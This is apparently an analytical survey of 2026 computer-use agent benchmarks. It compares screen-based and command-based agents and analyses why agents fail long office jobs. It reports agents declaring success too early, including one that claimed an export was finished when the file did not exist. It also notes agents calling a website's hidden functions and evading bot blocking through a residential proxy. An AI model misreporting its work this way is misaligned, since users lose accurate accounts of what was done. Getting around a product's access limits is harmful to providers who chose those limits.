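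Grounding has improved along with scores on these longer tests. GPT-6 Astra hit 92.7% of the small targets in ScreenSpot-Pro without extra tools, compared with 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Time per task

On short tasks, agents have generally been slower than people. The students in the original OSWorld study took a median of two minutes per task. On the short desktop tasks of *OpenComputer*, GPT-5.4 averaged almost five minutes and Claude Sonnet 4.6 more than ten. The two sets of tasks differ, but probably not enough to explain the gap.

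On long jobs, agents may now be faster than skilled people. OpenAI estimates that GPT-6 Astra takes roughly 40 minutes on an OSWorld 2.0 job and GPT-5.6 Sol roughly 75, while a skilled person's median is about 96. A plausible reason is that long jobs involve a lot of reading, which models do much faster than people.

However, OpenAI's times come from simulations of how long each response would take, cover only the offline jobs, and include jobs that the agent got wrong. For example, a person might finish an expense claim in 96 minutes. If an agent produces a nearly finished claim in 40 minutes but someone then spends an hour finding out which part is wrong, the agent has saved no time.

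Developers are shortening the time agents take in several ways. OpenAI updated both the model and the harness of its Codex agent, and reports that together the changes let it complete tasks on Mind2Web, a test of website use, 1.9 times as fast as with GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models generate output up to 30% faster than the versions released in September.

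### Forecasts and results

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. It forecast that agents would score 65% on OSWorld by the middle of 2025, up from 38% for OpenAI's first computer-use agent. At the end of July 2025, the best system that XLANG Lab had tested was CoACT-1, a harness that could run code, which scored 60.8%. The best model by itself scored 43.9%.

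Systems passed 65% a few months later. Agent S3 scored 69.9% in October 2025 with ten attempts per task, and in December a system passed 65% with one attempt for the first time. A model working alone from screenshots passed 65% in March 2026, when XLANG Lab tested Claude Sonnet 4.6. The forecast was therefore three to eight months too early, depending on what counts as an agent, though a forecast of slow progress would have been further off. XLANG Lab's repairs to the test had probably also made it a little easier by then.

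Patel's dates are harder to check because they concern real work. Douglas and Bricken of Anthropic expected agents to be able to do a person's taxes reliably by the end of 2026, but Patel doubted it. With a few weeks of the year left, the scores support Patel's doubt. The expense claim in OSWorld 2.0 resembles doing taxes on a smaller scale, since both require searching email and bank records, asking for missing information and filing a form. The agent with the highest published success rate finishes fewer than half of jobs this long, and it was tested on a version of the benchmark that its own developer had altered.

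Patel also gave even odds that by 2028 an AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish. A rough projection gives a similar date. In September 2026, Fable 5.1 failed to finish 58% of OSWorld 2.0 jobs. If that rate halved every six months, as failures on OSWorld-Verified did, agents would finish 95% of the jobs by about the middle of 2028. But the OSWorld-Verified trend covers only two halvings on a much easier test, and long jobs may not follow it. XLANG Lab found that completion fell towards zero on the longest jobs even where partial scores stayed high.

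## What agents still get wrong on a screen

Completion rates on long jobs are low, but they don't record why agents fail. If agents mostly misread the screen, miss the button or act too late, the remaining difficulty is sensorimotor, as Moravec's paradox would suggest. Forgetting instructions or stopping before the work is finished would be much the same problem for an agent that worked entirely through commands.

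### Failures on long office jobs

*OSWORLD 2.0* reports that agents in XLANG Lab's tests usually failed because they lost track of requirements, missed information that arrived while they were working, guessed when they should have asked the user, or finished without checking the result. They seldom failed because they couldn't click or write code.

In one task, an agent fills in a purchase-order form for an accountant, following rules that a manager has posted in a team chat. While the agent works, a new message raises the limit on hardware spending from $1,000 to $2,000 and changes the approved supplier. The agent has to notice the message and recheck entries it has already made. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the form's structure intact but missed a late approval. GPT-5.5 edited the file behind the spreadsheet directly and overwrote a row it should have left alone.

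On a visa application, the applicant's bank certificate showed $12,000, but the programme cost $18,000. Opus 4.7 noticed the shortfall and asked for a new certificate, while weaker models submitted incomplete applications. In the expense claim described earlier, one run submitted its report after 493 steps and scored 76%. It lost marks over the location used for the daily allowance and some missing attachment images.

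Agents also put little effort into finding such errors. Recovering from mistakes and repairing them took up less than 7% of activity in every model XLANG Lab analysed. Finding things on the screen was the most common activity, at 15.5%, while checking results made up 9.8%.

The team also labelled every run, successful or not, with any problems that appeared in it. A run could have several labels.

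| Problem | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Result plausible but not exact | 85% | 84% |
| Stopped or declared success too early | 83% | 80% |
| Kept retrying without getting further | 56% | 91% |
| Drifted from the plan or the goal | 48% | 54% |
| Misread or mishandled the screen | 20% | 46% |
| Ran out of steps or time | 1% | 24% |

These figures support the main finding, since stopping too early was far more common than trouble with the screen. But Opus 4.7 still had trouble with the screen in 46% of its runs. That label covers misreading the layout or the current selection, as well as clicking in the wrong place, so it is broader than the basic control that XLANG Lab thinks agents have mastered.

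GPT-5.5's lower figure may only mean that it used the screen less often. It made meaningful use of the interface as a person would in 29 of 108 runs, compared with 87 for Opus 4.7, and otherwise relied on code and files. GPT-5.5 also labelled the runs, including its own, although people then verified the labels.

XLANG Lab's other main claim is that agents do worst when they have to work out and keep track of information they haven't been given directly, such as an employee number that appears only in an old report. The raw scores don't clearly support this. Each job can belong to several of the groups below, and the scores include partial credit, with full completion in brackets.

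| What the job demands | Jobs | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferring unstated information | 43 | 50.4% (18.6%) | 47.3% (14.0%) |
| Keeping track of many items | 43 | 52.5% (11.6%) | 50.6% (14.0%) |
| Resolving conflicting sources | 39 | 48.0% (15.4%) | 51.4% (20.5%) |
| Reacting to changes during the job | 10 | 45.1% (30.0%) | 46.2% (30.0%) |
| Precise visual or spatial work | 45 | 43.9% (13.3%) | 51.2% (11.1%) |
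| Editing images, video, audio or 3D models | 30 | 44.0% (13.3%) | 47.0% (6.7%) |

Opus 4.7 had lower partial scores on visual work than on any of the four kinds of job that involve hidden or changing information. GPT-5.5 completed fewer of the visual and media jobs than of the others. XLANG Lab warns that a job can fail for reasons unrelated to its group, so the lab bases its claim on a separate judgement of whether each run reached the difficulty and failed because of it. This is a sensible precaution, but it makes the claim depend on how the reviewers interpreted the runs.

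Some of the visual failures were clearly errors of perception. One task was to cover every giant spider in a 19-second video game clip with black boxes. The agent chose a suitable tool, checked the clip's length and wrote a script with 14 timed boxes. About eight and a half seconds in, the spider was on the left of the picture and the box was on the right. Elsewhere the agent used oversized boxes that hid much of the background. It knew how to edit video but lost marks because it couldn't locate the spiders precisely in still frames. This fits Moravec's observation that skills people evolved long ago, such as spotting a moving animal, are hard to reproduce in machines.

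### Jobs that people finish quickly

Another result from the same study seems to support Moravec's paradox more directly. XLANG Lab sorted the jobs by how long they take a skilled person and by how well agents did on them. A job counted as easy for agents if their average partial score was above 70%, and as hard if it was below 30%. Of the jobs that take a skilled person under 30 minutes, only 11.1% were easy for agents and 44.4% were hard.

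The percentages fit only one division of the 108 jobs: 9 take people under half an hour, 61 take between half an hour and two hours, and 38 take longer. The result therefore rests on the 9 quick jobs, of which one is easy, four are middling and four are hard. With so few, the true share of hard jobs among similar quick tasks could plausibly be anywhere from about a fifth to nearly three quarters.

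XLANG Lab's definition of difficulty for agents also makes easy jobs rare, because it averages the scores of five models. If these were the five in its other comparisons, they included Qwen 3.7-Plus and MiniMax M3, which scored only about 22% overall. A job on which both scored zero couldn't count as easy, because the average couldn't exceed 60% even if the other three models did the job perfectly.

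Agents also found the quick jobs easier than the slow ones. The share that was hard for them was 44.4% for the quick jobs, 57.4% for the middle group and 76.3% for the longest. If the strong version of the paradox were true, and difficulty for machines ran opposite to difficulty for people, the share would fall as jobs got longer. These figures are compatible with a weaker version, in which agents still fail at some things that people do without effort.

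XLANG Lab attributes agents' shortfall on quick tasks to two demands: reacting in time to a changing screen and judging images or video by eye. It contrasts this result with software engineering, where Kwa and colleagues found that how long a task takes a person is the main predictor of whether an agent succeeds. In graphical computer use, an agent may fail at a task that takes a person five minutes if the task depends on timing.

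### The moving pop-up

A hotel booking task shows the timing problem. The user wants a suite at a Paris hotel, and the agent only has to find the hotel, choose the room and stop at the checkout page. A promotional pop-up keeps drifting across the screen, covering part of the search results. In the run that XLANG Lab describes, the agent took a screenshot, found the close button, worked out its coordinates and clicked. By then the pop-up had moved, so the click missed. The next screenshot showed the pop-up in another corner, and the agent missed again.

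Suppose a pop-up moves at 50 pixels per second and its close button is 40 pixels wide. A click aimed at the button's centre misses if it arrives more than 0.4 seconds after the screenshot. If the model takes five seconds to respond, the click lands 250 pixels from the target. Better grounding doesn't help, because the coordinates were right for the screenshot, and longer reasoning makes the miss larger. A person watches the button and corrects their aim while moving the mouse.

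Failure on tasks with a continuously changing screen is the most clearly sensorimotor failure in the study, and XLANG Lab considers some of these tasks structurally impossible for agents that work from separate screenshots. But only 6 of the 108 jobs involve such a screen. Claude Opus 4.8, the best agent in June, failed to complete about 86 jobs, so these 6 could account for at most 7% of its failures.

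Opus 4.7 got past the pop-up and reached the checkout in its own run of the same job. GPT-5.5 also completed it, by typing code into the browser that found and called the website's hidden booking functions. In a version of the Chrome browser's dinosaur game, where the player jumps over obstacles, GPT-5.5 wrote a script that read the pixels and pressed the keys. Programs can react in milliseconds, so an agent that can write one doesn't need fast reactions itself. GPT-5.5 averaged 57.8% on the six jobs with moving screens, Opus 4.7 36.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 4.7%. GPT-5.5's lead is weak evidence of good timing, because the model sometimes avoided having to time its own actions.

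These workarounds suit games and web pages whose code the agent can access. They wouldn't help in a video call or on a remote desktop that sends only a picture, where an agent that relies on screenshots would still have to act on a scene that has already changed.

### Whether small errors are enough to explain the failures

Small errors alone might be enough to make agents fail long jobs, and the compounding formula offers a rough check. Leading agents complete 79–83% of the short tasks in the original OSWorld, which take them about 30 steps. If each step succeeds independently, they get 99.2–99.4% of steps right. Claude Opus 4.7 made 318 tool calls per job on OSWorld 2.0, 10.6 times as many. Raising 0.79 and 0.83 to the power of 10.6 gives a predicted completion rate of 8–14%, and Opus 4.7 fully completed 13.9% of the jobs.

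The match suggests that Opus 4.7 could be about as reliable per step on long jobs as on short ones, and that it scores lower on long jobs only because they have more steps. If so, poor memory or vision wouldn't be needed to explain the failures. But the same calculation is badly off for the other leading agents. Some of them batched their actions, and the table counts each action separately.

| Model | Actions per job | Predicted | Completed |
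|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, one action at a time | 318 | 8–14% | 13.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in batches | 597 | 1–2% | 18.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, one action at a time | 191 | 22–31% | 18.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, in batches | 482 | 2–5% | 20.6% |
| GPT-5.5, in batches | 150 | 31–39% | 13.0% |

The predictions range from 1% to 39%, while the actual rates range only from 13% to 21%. Opus 4.8 took two and a half times as many actions in batches as it did one at a time, yet completed slightly more jobs. The formula is still inaccurate if it counts turns instead of actions, because Opus 4.8 needed 103 turns per job in batches, which would predict a rate of 45–53%.

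The calculation is also very sensitive to the number of steps in the short tasks. XLANG Lab gives an average of about 30, but individual models may differ. If GPT-5.5 needed only 15 steps for a short task, its predicted success rate on the long jobs would fall from 31–39% to 9–16%, a range that includes the real figure. Because the prediction depends so heavily on the assumed step count, a match for one model is close to coincidence.

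Completion rates by job length don't follow the formula closely either. Opus 4.7 completed 20% of the 25 jobs that take people less than 45 minutes, 19% of those that take between 45 minutes and an hour and a half, and 17% of those that take up to about two and a quarter hours. It completed 5% of the next group and none of the 17 longest jobs. If errors accumulated steadily, the rate would normally fall visibly across the first three groups. Those groups contain only five, four and four completed jobs, but the agent failed four in five of even the shortest jobs, so it has trouble with something besides length.

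The formula leaves out some important factors. The action count includes retries, so an agent that makes and repairs more mistakes takes more steps. Long jobs contain requirements that short ones don't, such as noticing a message that changes the rules. They also demand more exact results, with about 27 checks that must all pass. Two agents with equal success per click could therefore have very different completion rates.

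### Studies that sort failures by cause

Several studies in 2026 looked for the causes in records of failed attempts. Their estimates of how often agents fail at seeing and clicking vary widely.

*Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (Choi, Ko and colleagues, 2026) classifies the failures of GPT-5.4-mini, a small model, on three tests using four categories. A cognitive failure is a misunderstanding of the goal or the next step, such as stopping too early. A visual misunderstanding is a misreading of the screen, such as mistaking a closed menu for an open one. Hidden operations are actions the screen doesn't show, such as a command inside a menu or a keyboard shortcut. A grounding error is a click that misses the target when the model has chosen the right one. An AI judge assigned every category for which it saw direct evidence.

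| Category | Failures on OSWorld |
|---|---|
| Cognitive failure | 82.6% |
| Visual misunderstanding | 73.1% |
| Hidden operation | 67.1% |
| Grounding error | 27.5% |

These percentages add up to about 250%, so a failed task had about two and a half causes on average. Missed clicks were the least common, but misreading the screen was almost as common as misunderstanding the task. The pattern reversed on WebForge, a test of website use, where grounding errors appeared in 70.0% of failures and hidden operations in 8.0%. Choi and colleagues attribute this to the design of web pages, which show most controls openly but crowd many small ones together. The WebForge sample had only 50 tasks.

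At the other extreme, only 2 of the 63 failures by AutoGLM, an agent built for phones, came mainly from seeing or acting in *ElderBench* (Zhan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The study collected smartphone requests from 28 people aged 59 to 84 and tested AutoGLM on 130 tasks in live apps. Zhan and colleagues read every failure and assigned a single primary cause to each. In 36 cases the agent misunderstood the request or kept looking for a function it couldn't use. In 21 it planned badly or lost track of what it had done, and in 4 it made a wrong assumption about the phone, such as that an app was installed.

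The requests partly explain that result. Some participants described a problem instead of naming an action, as in "The sound is too low, I cannot hear it", and AutoGLM sometimes treated such a request as a question to answer. Phones also have large buttons, so an agent would presumably misclick more often in a dense professional desktop program than on a phone's settings page.

*Are We There Yet?* (Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) studied everyday use by eight blind people, who gave an agent 1,258 commands over three weeks, mostly in Microsoft's office programs. With GPT-5 as its model, the agent completed 52.5% of them, although it received a text list of the controls as well as screenshots. Of the 597 failed attempts, 24.6% involved what the researchers call grounding errors, and 21.4% involved controls hidden behind menus or dialogs. In 17.1%, the agent followed a procedure it had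 learned instead of checking the screen. For example, it looked for Word's comment command under the Review tab, as Microsoft's documentation describes, although it was available under Home.

Their grounding category includes inventing controls and looking under the wrong tab. When asked to password-protect a Word document, the model looked for the command under Home, though it was under Review. Choi and colleagues would not count this as a grounding error, because the model didn't intend the right target. The two studies' figures, 24.6% and 27.5%, are close but measure different things.

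A fourth study, *GUITAR* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), grouped screens by function, such as a page for setting up directions in a map app, and counted how often eight agents failed on each group. On average, 20% of the groups accounted for 60.4% of the failures. Some of that concentration reflects how often agents used each group, since the busiest quarter accounted for about half of all steps. The study tested older models, most with freely available weights, and its grouping doesn't separate misreading a page from misclicking on it.

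### Testing perception by itself

Researchers studying failed runs have to guess what the agent perceived. Some tests measure perception directly by asking models questions about pictures, without giving them a task to carry out.

*Desktop-Delta Bench* (Pillai, Nayak and Chen, 2026) uses recordings of people doing office work on Linux computers to test whether models can follow what happened. In one task, models had to put three shuffled screenshots, taken seconds or minutes apart, in the order they occurred. Reviewers discarded any set that didn't have exactly one defensible order. The best model got 65.1% right, compared with 16.7% for random guessing. In another version, one screenshot came from a different recording, and models had to identify it and order the other two. The best score was 65.7%.

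This weakness could explain some of the failures that XLANG Lab attributes to skipped checking. A saved file may look the same as an unsaved one except for a single character in the title bar, and an agent that checks the screen but misses that character makes the same mistake as one that never checks. A screenshot can also be taken before a program has finished responding, so an agent that can't tell the old state from the new one may think it has made progress and plan its next steps on that basis.

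The test is harder than an agent's normal work because an agent's harness gives it the screenshots in the right order. Some errors also had little to do with vision, as models often repeated the order in which the screenshots were presented. Telling models what the task was made them 6.9 points better at spotting the odd screenshot but slightly worse at ordering three genuine ones.

In a second exercise, the models saw the screens just before and just after a single action and had to work out what the person had done. The best score for recognising clicks was 0.96 out of 1, on a measure that penalises both missed and false detections, while the best score for drags was 0.76. When a model did recognise a drag, it usually placed the start and end points well. Pillai and colleagues conclude that identifying the kind of action was harder than locating it. Bout and colleagues found that models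 were poor at choosing where to drag, but their models had to plan the drag without seeing the result.

Models also make visual errors in tests outside computer use. In *StateSight* (2026), a test of reconstructing spatial arrangements from pictures, the largest category of error was misperceiving or misreconstructing the image. *HumanSightBench* (2026) contains 2,876 questions about pictures, chosen because ordinary people answer them reliably. The questions cover skills such as reading text, counting and tracking objects, and models showed consistent weaknesses on them.

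These results are the best current evidence for a version of the paradox limited to vision. Occasional misreadings matter because a computer-use agent reads dozens or hundreds of screenshots in one job and needs to read nearly all of them correctly.

### How the definition decides the cause

One mistake from the study by Choi and colleagues shows why agents' errors are hard to classify consistently. An agent was supposed to enter a formula in a spreadsheet's "Total Earned" column but put it in the "Total Hours" column. Choi and colleagues call this misreading the screen, but it could be classified differently under the other studies' categories.

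| Study | Where the mistake could go |
|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Visual misunderstanding |
| Zhan and colleagues | Planning and state tracking, or seeing and acting |
| Kodandaram and colleagues | Grounding, or a wrongly formed instruction |
| *OSWORLD 2.0* | Inexact result, stopping too early and trouble with the screen, all at once |

The agent misread a heading, chose the wrong cell as a result, clicked that cell accurately, and then didn't notice the result. A reviewer could blame perception, as the earliest cause, or checking, as the last chance to prevent the failure. Studies that allow only one label per failure have to choose between such causes, while others can record them all. This is a large part of why trouble with seeing or acting can be the main cause of 3% of one agent's failures while misreading the screen plays a part in 73% of another's.

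The kinds of mistakes agents make also depend on what people ask them to do. Vague requests lead to misunderstandings, crowded web pages to missed clicks, and jobs with changing rules to missed messages. No study can therefore give a general figure for the share of failures that are sensorimotor.

Changing one thing and seeing which failures disappear is more informative than having a reviewer label them. Zhan and colleagues rewrote 100 of the older people's requests as short, explicit instructions and left the tasks and phones unchanged. AutoGLM's successes rose from 37 to 61, so the wording of the requests caused at least some of the failures, however a reviewer would have labeled them. But 39 tasks still failed with clear instructions, a larger share than the two cases of seeing or acting could explain.

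Choi and colleagues did something similar with vision. When they gave GPT-5.4-mini full screenshots from similar past tasks as examples, misreadings fell slightly, from 73.1% to 69.6% of failures, while missed clicks rose from 27.5% to 36.1%. Cropping the examples to the area around each successful action cut misreadings by 37.3 points and raised the success rate by a third, compared with using full screenshots. The model's visual ability was the same in both cases, so many of its misreadings probably came from attending to the wrong part of a crowded screen. People learn where to look by using software, and the cropped examples provided some of the same guidance without further training.

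## The same tasks done by screen and by command

Reviewers often attribute the same failed run to different causes, so their figures don't show how much working through a screen hurts agents' performance. A more direct test is to give agents the same tasks by screen and by command, as Zhou and colleagues did in June 2026 with 440 desktop tasks in 18 applications.

### A matched comparison

The researchers started with the tasks in *OpenComputer* and kept those for applications that already had a CLI-Anything wrapper. They rewrote the instructions, which had often described what to click, to state only the desired result. They also removed tasks that made sense only by screen or only by command, added others for balance and inspected the final set by hand. For each task, the screen and command-line agents got the same instruction, starting state and checking program.

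The prompts allowed screen agents to use the mouse and keyboard but not to open a terminal or script editor, even by clicking on one. Command agents could read files but could make changes only with the wrapper's commands or others it recommended, so they could not write a Python script to edit a file. If no permitted command could do a task, they had to declare it infeasible.

| Model | Screen | Commands |
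|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 24.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% | 24.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1% | 25.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | not tested | 48.2% |

The best screen agent, GPT-5.4, passed 59.1% of the tasks, and the best command agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, passed 48.2%. That 11-point gap understates the screen's advantage in this test, because GPT-5.5 is the stronger model. The three models tested both ways passed about twice as many tasks by screen. Commands were faster, though, with Codex with GPT-5.5 averaging 188 seconds per task and GPT-5.4 averaging 456.

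Zhou and colleagues report results by kind of work, not by application, but seven of the 12 kinds each cover a single application. The group sizes below are calculated from the percentages. The last column comes from a second experiment with extra commands.

| Kind of work | Tasks | Screen, GPT-5.4 | Commands, GPT-5.5 | With added commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual design (GIMP, Krita, draw.io) | 51 | 47.1% | 54.9% | 66.7% |
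| Audio (Audacity, MuseScore) | 49 | 73.5% | 42.9% | 81.6% |
| Notes and references (Obsidian, Zotero) | 49 | 42.9% | 22.4% | 81.6% |
| 3D models (FreeCAD, CloudCompare) | 49 | 46.9% | 67.3% | 73.5% |
| Graphics debugging (RenderDoc) | 41 | 51.2% | 9.8% | 48.8% |
| Documents (LibreOffice Writer) | 39 | 51.3% | 64.1% | 56.4% |
| Video and streaming (Shotcut, OBS) | 38 | 60.5% | 60.5% | 86.8% |
| Spreadsheets (LibreOffice Calc) | 36 | 61.1% | 47.2% | 41.7% |
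| Presentations (LibreOffice Impress) | 32 | 78.1% | 46.9% | 65.6% |
| Video calls (Zoom) | 20 | 70.0% | 50.0% | 95.0% |
| Game development (Godot) | 19 | 84.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Web (Chrome) | 17 | 88.2% | 35.3% | 35.3% |

The command agent's results varied much more between kinds of work than the screen agent's. The command agent did slightly better on visual design. Many of those tasks involved diagrams, and a diagram file is a list of shapes, labels and connections that an agent can write directly with commands.

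In one diagram task, agents had to draw a four-page plan of a software system, with named pages, labelled boxes and a few connecting lines. Every command agent completed it by adding the pages and boxes one command at a time, while every screen agent failed. In the runs that Zhou and colleagues describe, the screen agents ran out of steps with most of the pages, labels or connecting lines still missing.

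The opposite happened with an audiobook in Audacity. The task was to add a label track with four chapter titles, which could go anywhere in the recording. Every screen agent did this through Audacity's menus. Every command agent failed, because the available commands didn't reliably write the labels into the project file.

### Commands built from the answer checks

The audiobook failure was typical. Zhou and colleagues read 80 failed runs by the best agent of each kind and attributed 93.8% of the command agent's failures to missing or faulty commands. In one, the agent had to relabel four objects in a FreeCAD file. The wrapper crashed trying to read the file as its own project format and had no other way to change a label, so the agent declared the task infeasible.

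Commands can also leave out defaults that the screen fills in. Another FreeCAD task was to add a sphere labelled "Planet". A sphere added through the menus automatically gets the internal name "Sphere", and the user changes only the label. The command agent used "Planet" as the internal name too, so the checking program couldn't find the object.

To estimate how much of the gap came from such faults, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.5 compare every check with the wrappers' code. The existing commands could reliably produce the right result for only 37.6% of the checks. GPT-5.5 then wrote or repaired commands for the rest, testing them on the checking programs until they covered every check. With the new commands, the same agent passed 69.3% of the tasks, up from 48.2%, and took slightly less time.

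The 69.3% is not a fair score for command agents in general, because the added commands came from the answer checks and let the agent change exactly what the test would inspect, in the form it would accept. Someone building a wrapper for ordinary use doesn't know which operations people will ask for. Even with these commands, the agent failed about three in ten tasks, so it still had trouble choosing and combining them.

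The ban on free programming has the opposite effect. A coding agent would normally edit a spreadsheet with a few lines of Python, and Epoch AI warns that terminal and Python ability can account for differences in OSWorld scores. Without scripts, GPT-5.4 solved none of the 36 spreadsheet tasks by command, but 22 by screen. Zhou and colleagues imposed the ban to separate the effect of the interface from general coding ability, and they say their results don't show what an unrestricted agent could do.

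*OpenComputer* did allow scripts, in a smaller comparison of 343 tasks from 14 applications. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 73.0% by screen and 67.2% by command, a gap of 6 points instead of the 24 that Zhou and colleagues found. The smaller gap can't be credited entirely to scripts, because *OpenComputer* first removed the applications that didn't suit commands. But it suggests that the ban on scripts accounts for a good part of the 24 points.

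The fairest comparison would offer exactly the same operations on screen and by command. *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* comes close. It gave Gemini Flash models the operations of programs built for the study, once as on-screen controls and once as text requests.

| Task | Screen | Text requests |
|---|---|---|
| Following directions through a building | 85.2 | 83.9 |
| Finding a place by asking a guide | 63.4 | 67.4 |
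| Marking parts of a 3D scan | 28.1 | 26.7 |
| Marking objects in a video | 94.6 | 95.8 |

The scores, each out of 100, differ by at most four points, and neither screen nor command is consistently ahead. The programs were designed for an agent to use, so their controls were probably easier to find than Audacity's menus. The result still suggests that using the screen puts a recent model at little disadvantage when everything it needs is visible. In ordinary software, much of the difference between the two routes comes from which operations each offers and how hard they are to find.

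### Knowing the steps and carrying them out

Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 completed only one more task out of 176 when the instructions gave the full procedure. The tasks mainly required working through an application's menus. One was to create three Audacity tracks called "Drums", "Bass" and "Synth", in that order. The longer instructions for this task gave the menu path for adding a track, how to rename it and the shortcut for saving.

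The success rate rose from 59.7% to 60.2%, and the average share of checks passed from 74.0% to 75.8%. Time per task fell by a fifth, presumably because the agent no longer had to search for the right menu.

With written steps, the number of failures fell only from 71 to 70, which changes how to read the researchers' own classification of failures. Of the 80 failed screen runs they read, they attributed 61.3% to carrying out a procedure wrongly, such as skipping a confirmation or stopping too early, and the other 38.7% to not finding the right control. Both descriptions suggest that the agent didn't know the program well enough, but if that were so, written steps should have prevented many of the failures.

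Knowing the steps therefore seems to have been a small part of the problem for this model. It still had to recognise each control, keep track of what had already changed and complete a long sequence without a mistake. In one failed run from the main test, the agent created three labels in Audacity at the right times and opened a dialog to export them as a text file. It then reported that it had finished without checking for the file, which did not exist.

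The test can't rule out a modest benefit. With 176 tasks, normal variation between runs could obscure a true gain of a few points, and the net change of one task may reflect several tasks that improved and several that got worse.

### What agents do when they can choose

Most working agents can use both the screen and commands. In *OSWORLD 2.0*, agents received screenshots but could also open a terminal, edit files or call a website's functions from code. Across all runs, mouse clicks made up 27.4% of actions and terminal commands 24.7%.

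Among the leading models, GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, APIs and files, while Claude Opus 4.7 spent about 37% on those and about 37% on the graphical interface. These figures come from one run per job, and the harness may partly explain the difference. The Claude models acted through a tool with named actions such as clicking and typing. GPT-5.5 wrote even its mouse movements as Python code, which may have made it more likely to write other code.

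Neither style was clearly better. When both models could batch their actions, their partial scores were almost equal. Opus 4.7 fully completed more tasks but generated about four times as many tokens.

A presentation task produced a typical failure of each kind. In the office suite WPS, the agent had to build a Morph transition, which makes objects glide from their places on one slide to their places on the next. GPT-5.5 instead generated a series of picture frames, which may look like movement when played but don't contain the transition that the user asked for and would want to edit later. Opus 4.7 searched and edited manually in the program itself, and ended with pictures in roughly the right places but no proper Morph transition.

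The same contrast appeared in a video-editing task. GPT-5.5 made a video that resembled the target but did not build the editing timeline behind it. Opus 4.7 built part of the timeline and kept repairing it without getting it right. An agent that works on files can overlook what the application requires, while one that works on the screen can spend its steps on small corrections without finishing the job.

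XLANG Lab also suspects that switching back and forth between the two styles itself causes failures. MiniMax M3 switched the most, in about 24% of its activity, and scored zero on 45% of the jobs, compared with 19% for GPT-5.5 and 31% for Opus 4.7. The lab warns against reading these figures as cause and effect. MiniMax M3 is a weaker model, and an agent may switch because it is already stuck.

Developers are now building agents that can choose between the screen and commands. *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) and *CUA-Master* (2026) describe models that can click in one action and run a command in the next. Some other systems have one agent that operates the screen, another that writes code, and a coordinator that divides the work between them. *OpenGCUA* (2026) goes further by letting the model write a single program that mixes clicks, commands and API calls, so a loop can include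 any of them.

Mixing screen actions and commands can cause errors. If a command changes a file while a program has it open, the program's window may still show the old version. An agent that relies on the window may then repeat the change or save the old version over the new one. *CUA-Universe* therefore includes small adapters that refresh the window after a command edits the file.

The researchers also trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 4,900 successful attempts at mixed tasks. The agent that produced these attempts got hints about which parts of a task suited commands, such as repeated or exact changes, and which suited the screen. On OSWorld, the trained model scored 16.8 points higher using both routes than it did through the screen alone, with 57% fewer steps. Some of the gain may come from the training, so it doesn't measure the value of commands alone, but it suggests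 that models can learn to choose between the routes.

### Software that commands can't reach

The value of screen skills depends on how much software has no usable commands or API, and existing counts cover small collections of programs. For its comparison, *OpenComputer* judged only 14 of its 33 desktop applications suitable for command agents. Zhou and colleagues kept 18 from the same collection. A wrapper didn't guarantee that a program was usable by command. In RenderDoc, the command agent passed 4 of 41 tasks with the original commands and 20 after GPT-5.5 rebuilt them.

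These programs are also easier cases than much business software, because researchers can install them, look at their files and often read their source code. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* says that many important applications have incomplete or inaccessible APIs. *Why I’m Still Bullish on GUI Agents in 2026*, an essay defending research on screen agents, gives the example of a company whose finance system runs on an internal machine. Employees log in through a remote desktop, which shows them that machine's screen, and approve expenses in a decades-old program. The program has no API and no web page whose code an agent could read.

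The wrapper approach doesn't help an outside agent there, because the agent receives only a picture and can send back only clicks and keystrokes. The example is realistic, but neither source gives figures for how common such systems are. The company could give an agent access to the machine itself, and then commands might work.

Websites that restrict automated access are a different case. XLANG Lab copied web services partly because real sites block bots, and it also sent its agents' web traffic through a residential proxy, which makes visits appear to come from a home internet connection. This is evidence that blocking is common enough to disrupt tests, but not that agents can avoid it by using the screen. A site that detects automated visitors may block an agent that clicks as readily as one that sends requests.

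A restriction can also be deliberate. The essay describes building an agent that operates the programming tool Cursor through its windows, because Cursor doesn't let scripts control what happens inside the application. Using the screen gets around that limit, but a company that has chosen not to offer an API may not want agents using its product at all.

On Android phones, Gu and colleagues found commands that could do nearly nine in ten tasks, including 101 of the 117 in MobileWorld. MobileWorld is a harder test than AndroidWorld and uses more online services. Some of the remaining tasks needed information that appeared only inside an app, such as the total in a shopping cart or the labels on a place in Google Maps.

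Command agents could do less on an ordinary phone, partly because the developer channel that carried the commands is off by default. On MobileWorld, the agents also had tools that could query the database on an app's server, which no online shop would let a customer's agent do. But commands can gather information that apps don't display together. Gu and colleagues wrote 45 requests poorly suited to touchscreens, such as listing the apps allowed to use the phone's location. Command agents completed 61–69% of them, and screen agents completed 22–33%.

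### The 2026 argument for screen agents

The essay responds to a feeling among researchers in early 2026 that screen agents were a crowded field with little left to discover. It argues that the screen is the one interface shared by nearly all software made for people. An agent that can use it needs no special connection for each new program, and because programs have similar designs, skill in one should help with others.

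Coding agents weaken the part of this argument about cost. *CUA-Universe* used one to install 16 applications and to find, wrap or write commands for each, work that once took a programmer. But Zhou and colleagues' audit showed that such wrappers leave out a lot. A company may find the gaps worth filling in a program it uses every day. For a program that somebody needs only once, clicking will probably cost less than building and testing commands.

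The essay also points to work that needs visual judgement, such as copying the figures highlighted in red from a 50-page report, adjusting a design until it looks right, and reading scanned contracts into a form. These tasks give an agent more reason to view images than to use a mouse. It can read a scanned contract as an image and then fill in a spreadsheet by command, or change a design with a script and look at the result. It needs the mouse only when the program offers no other way to make the change.

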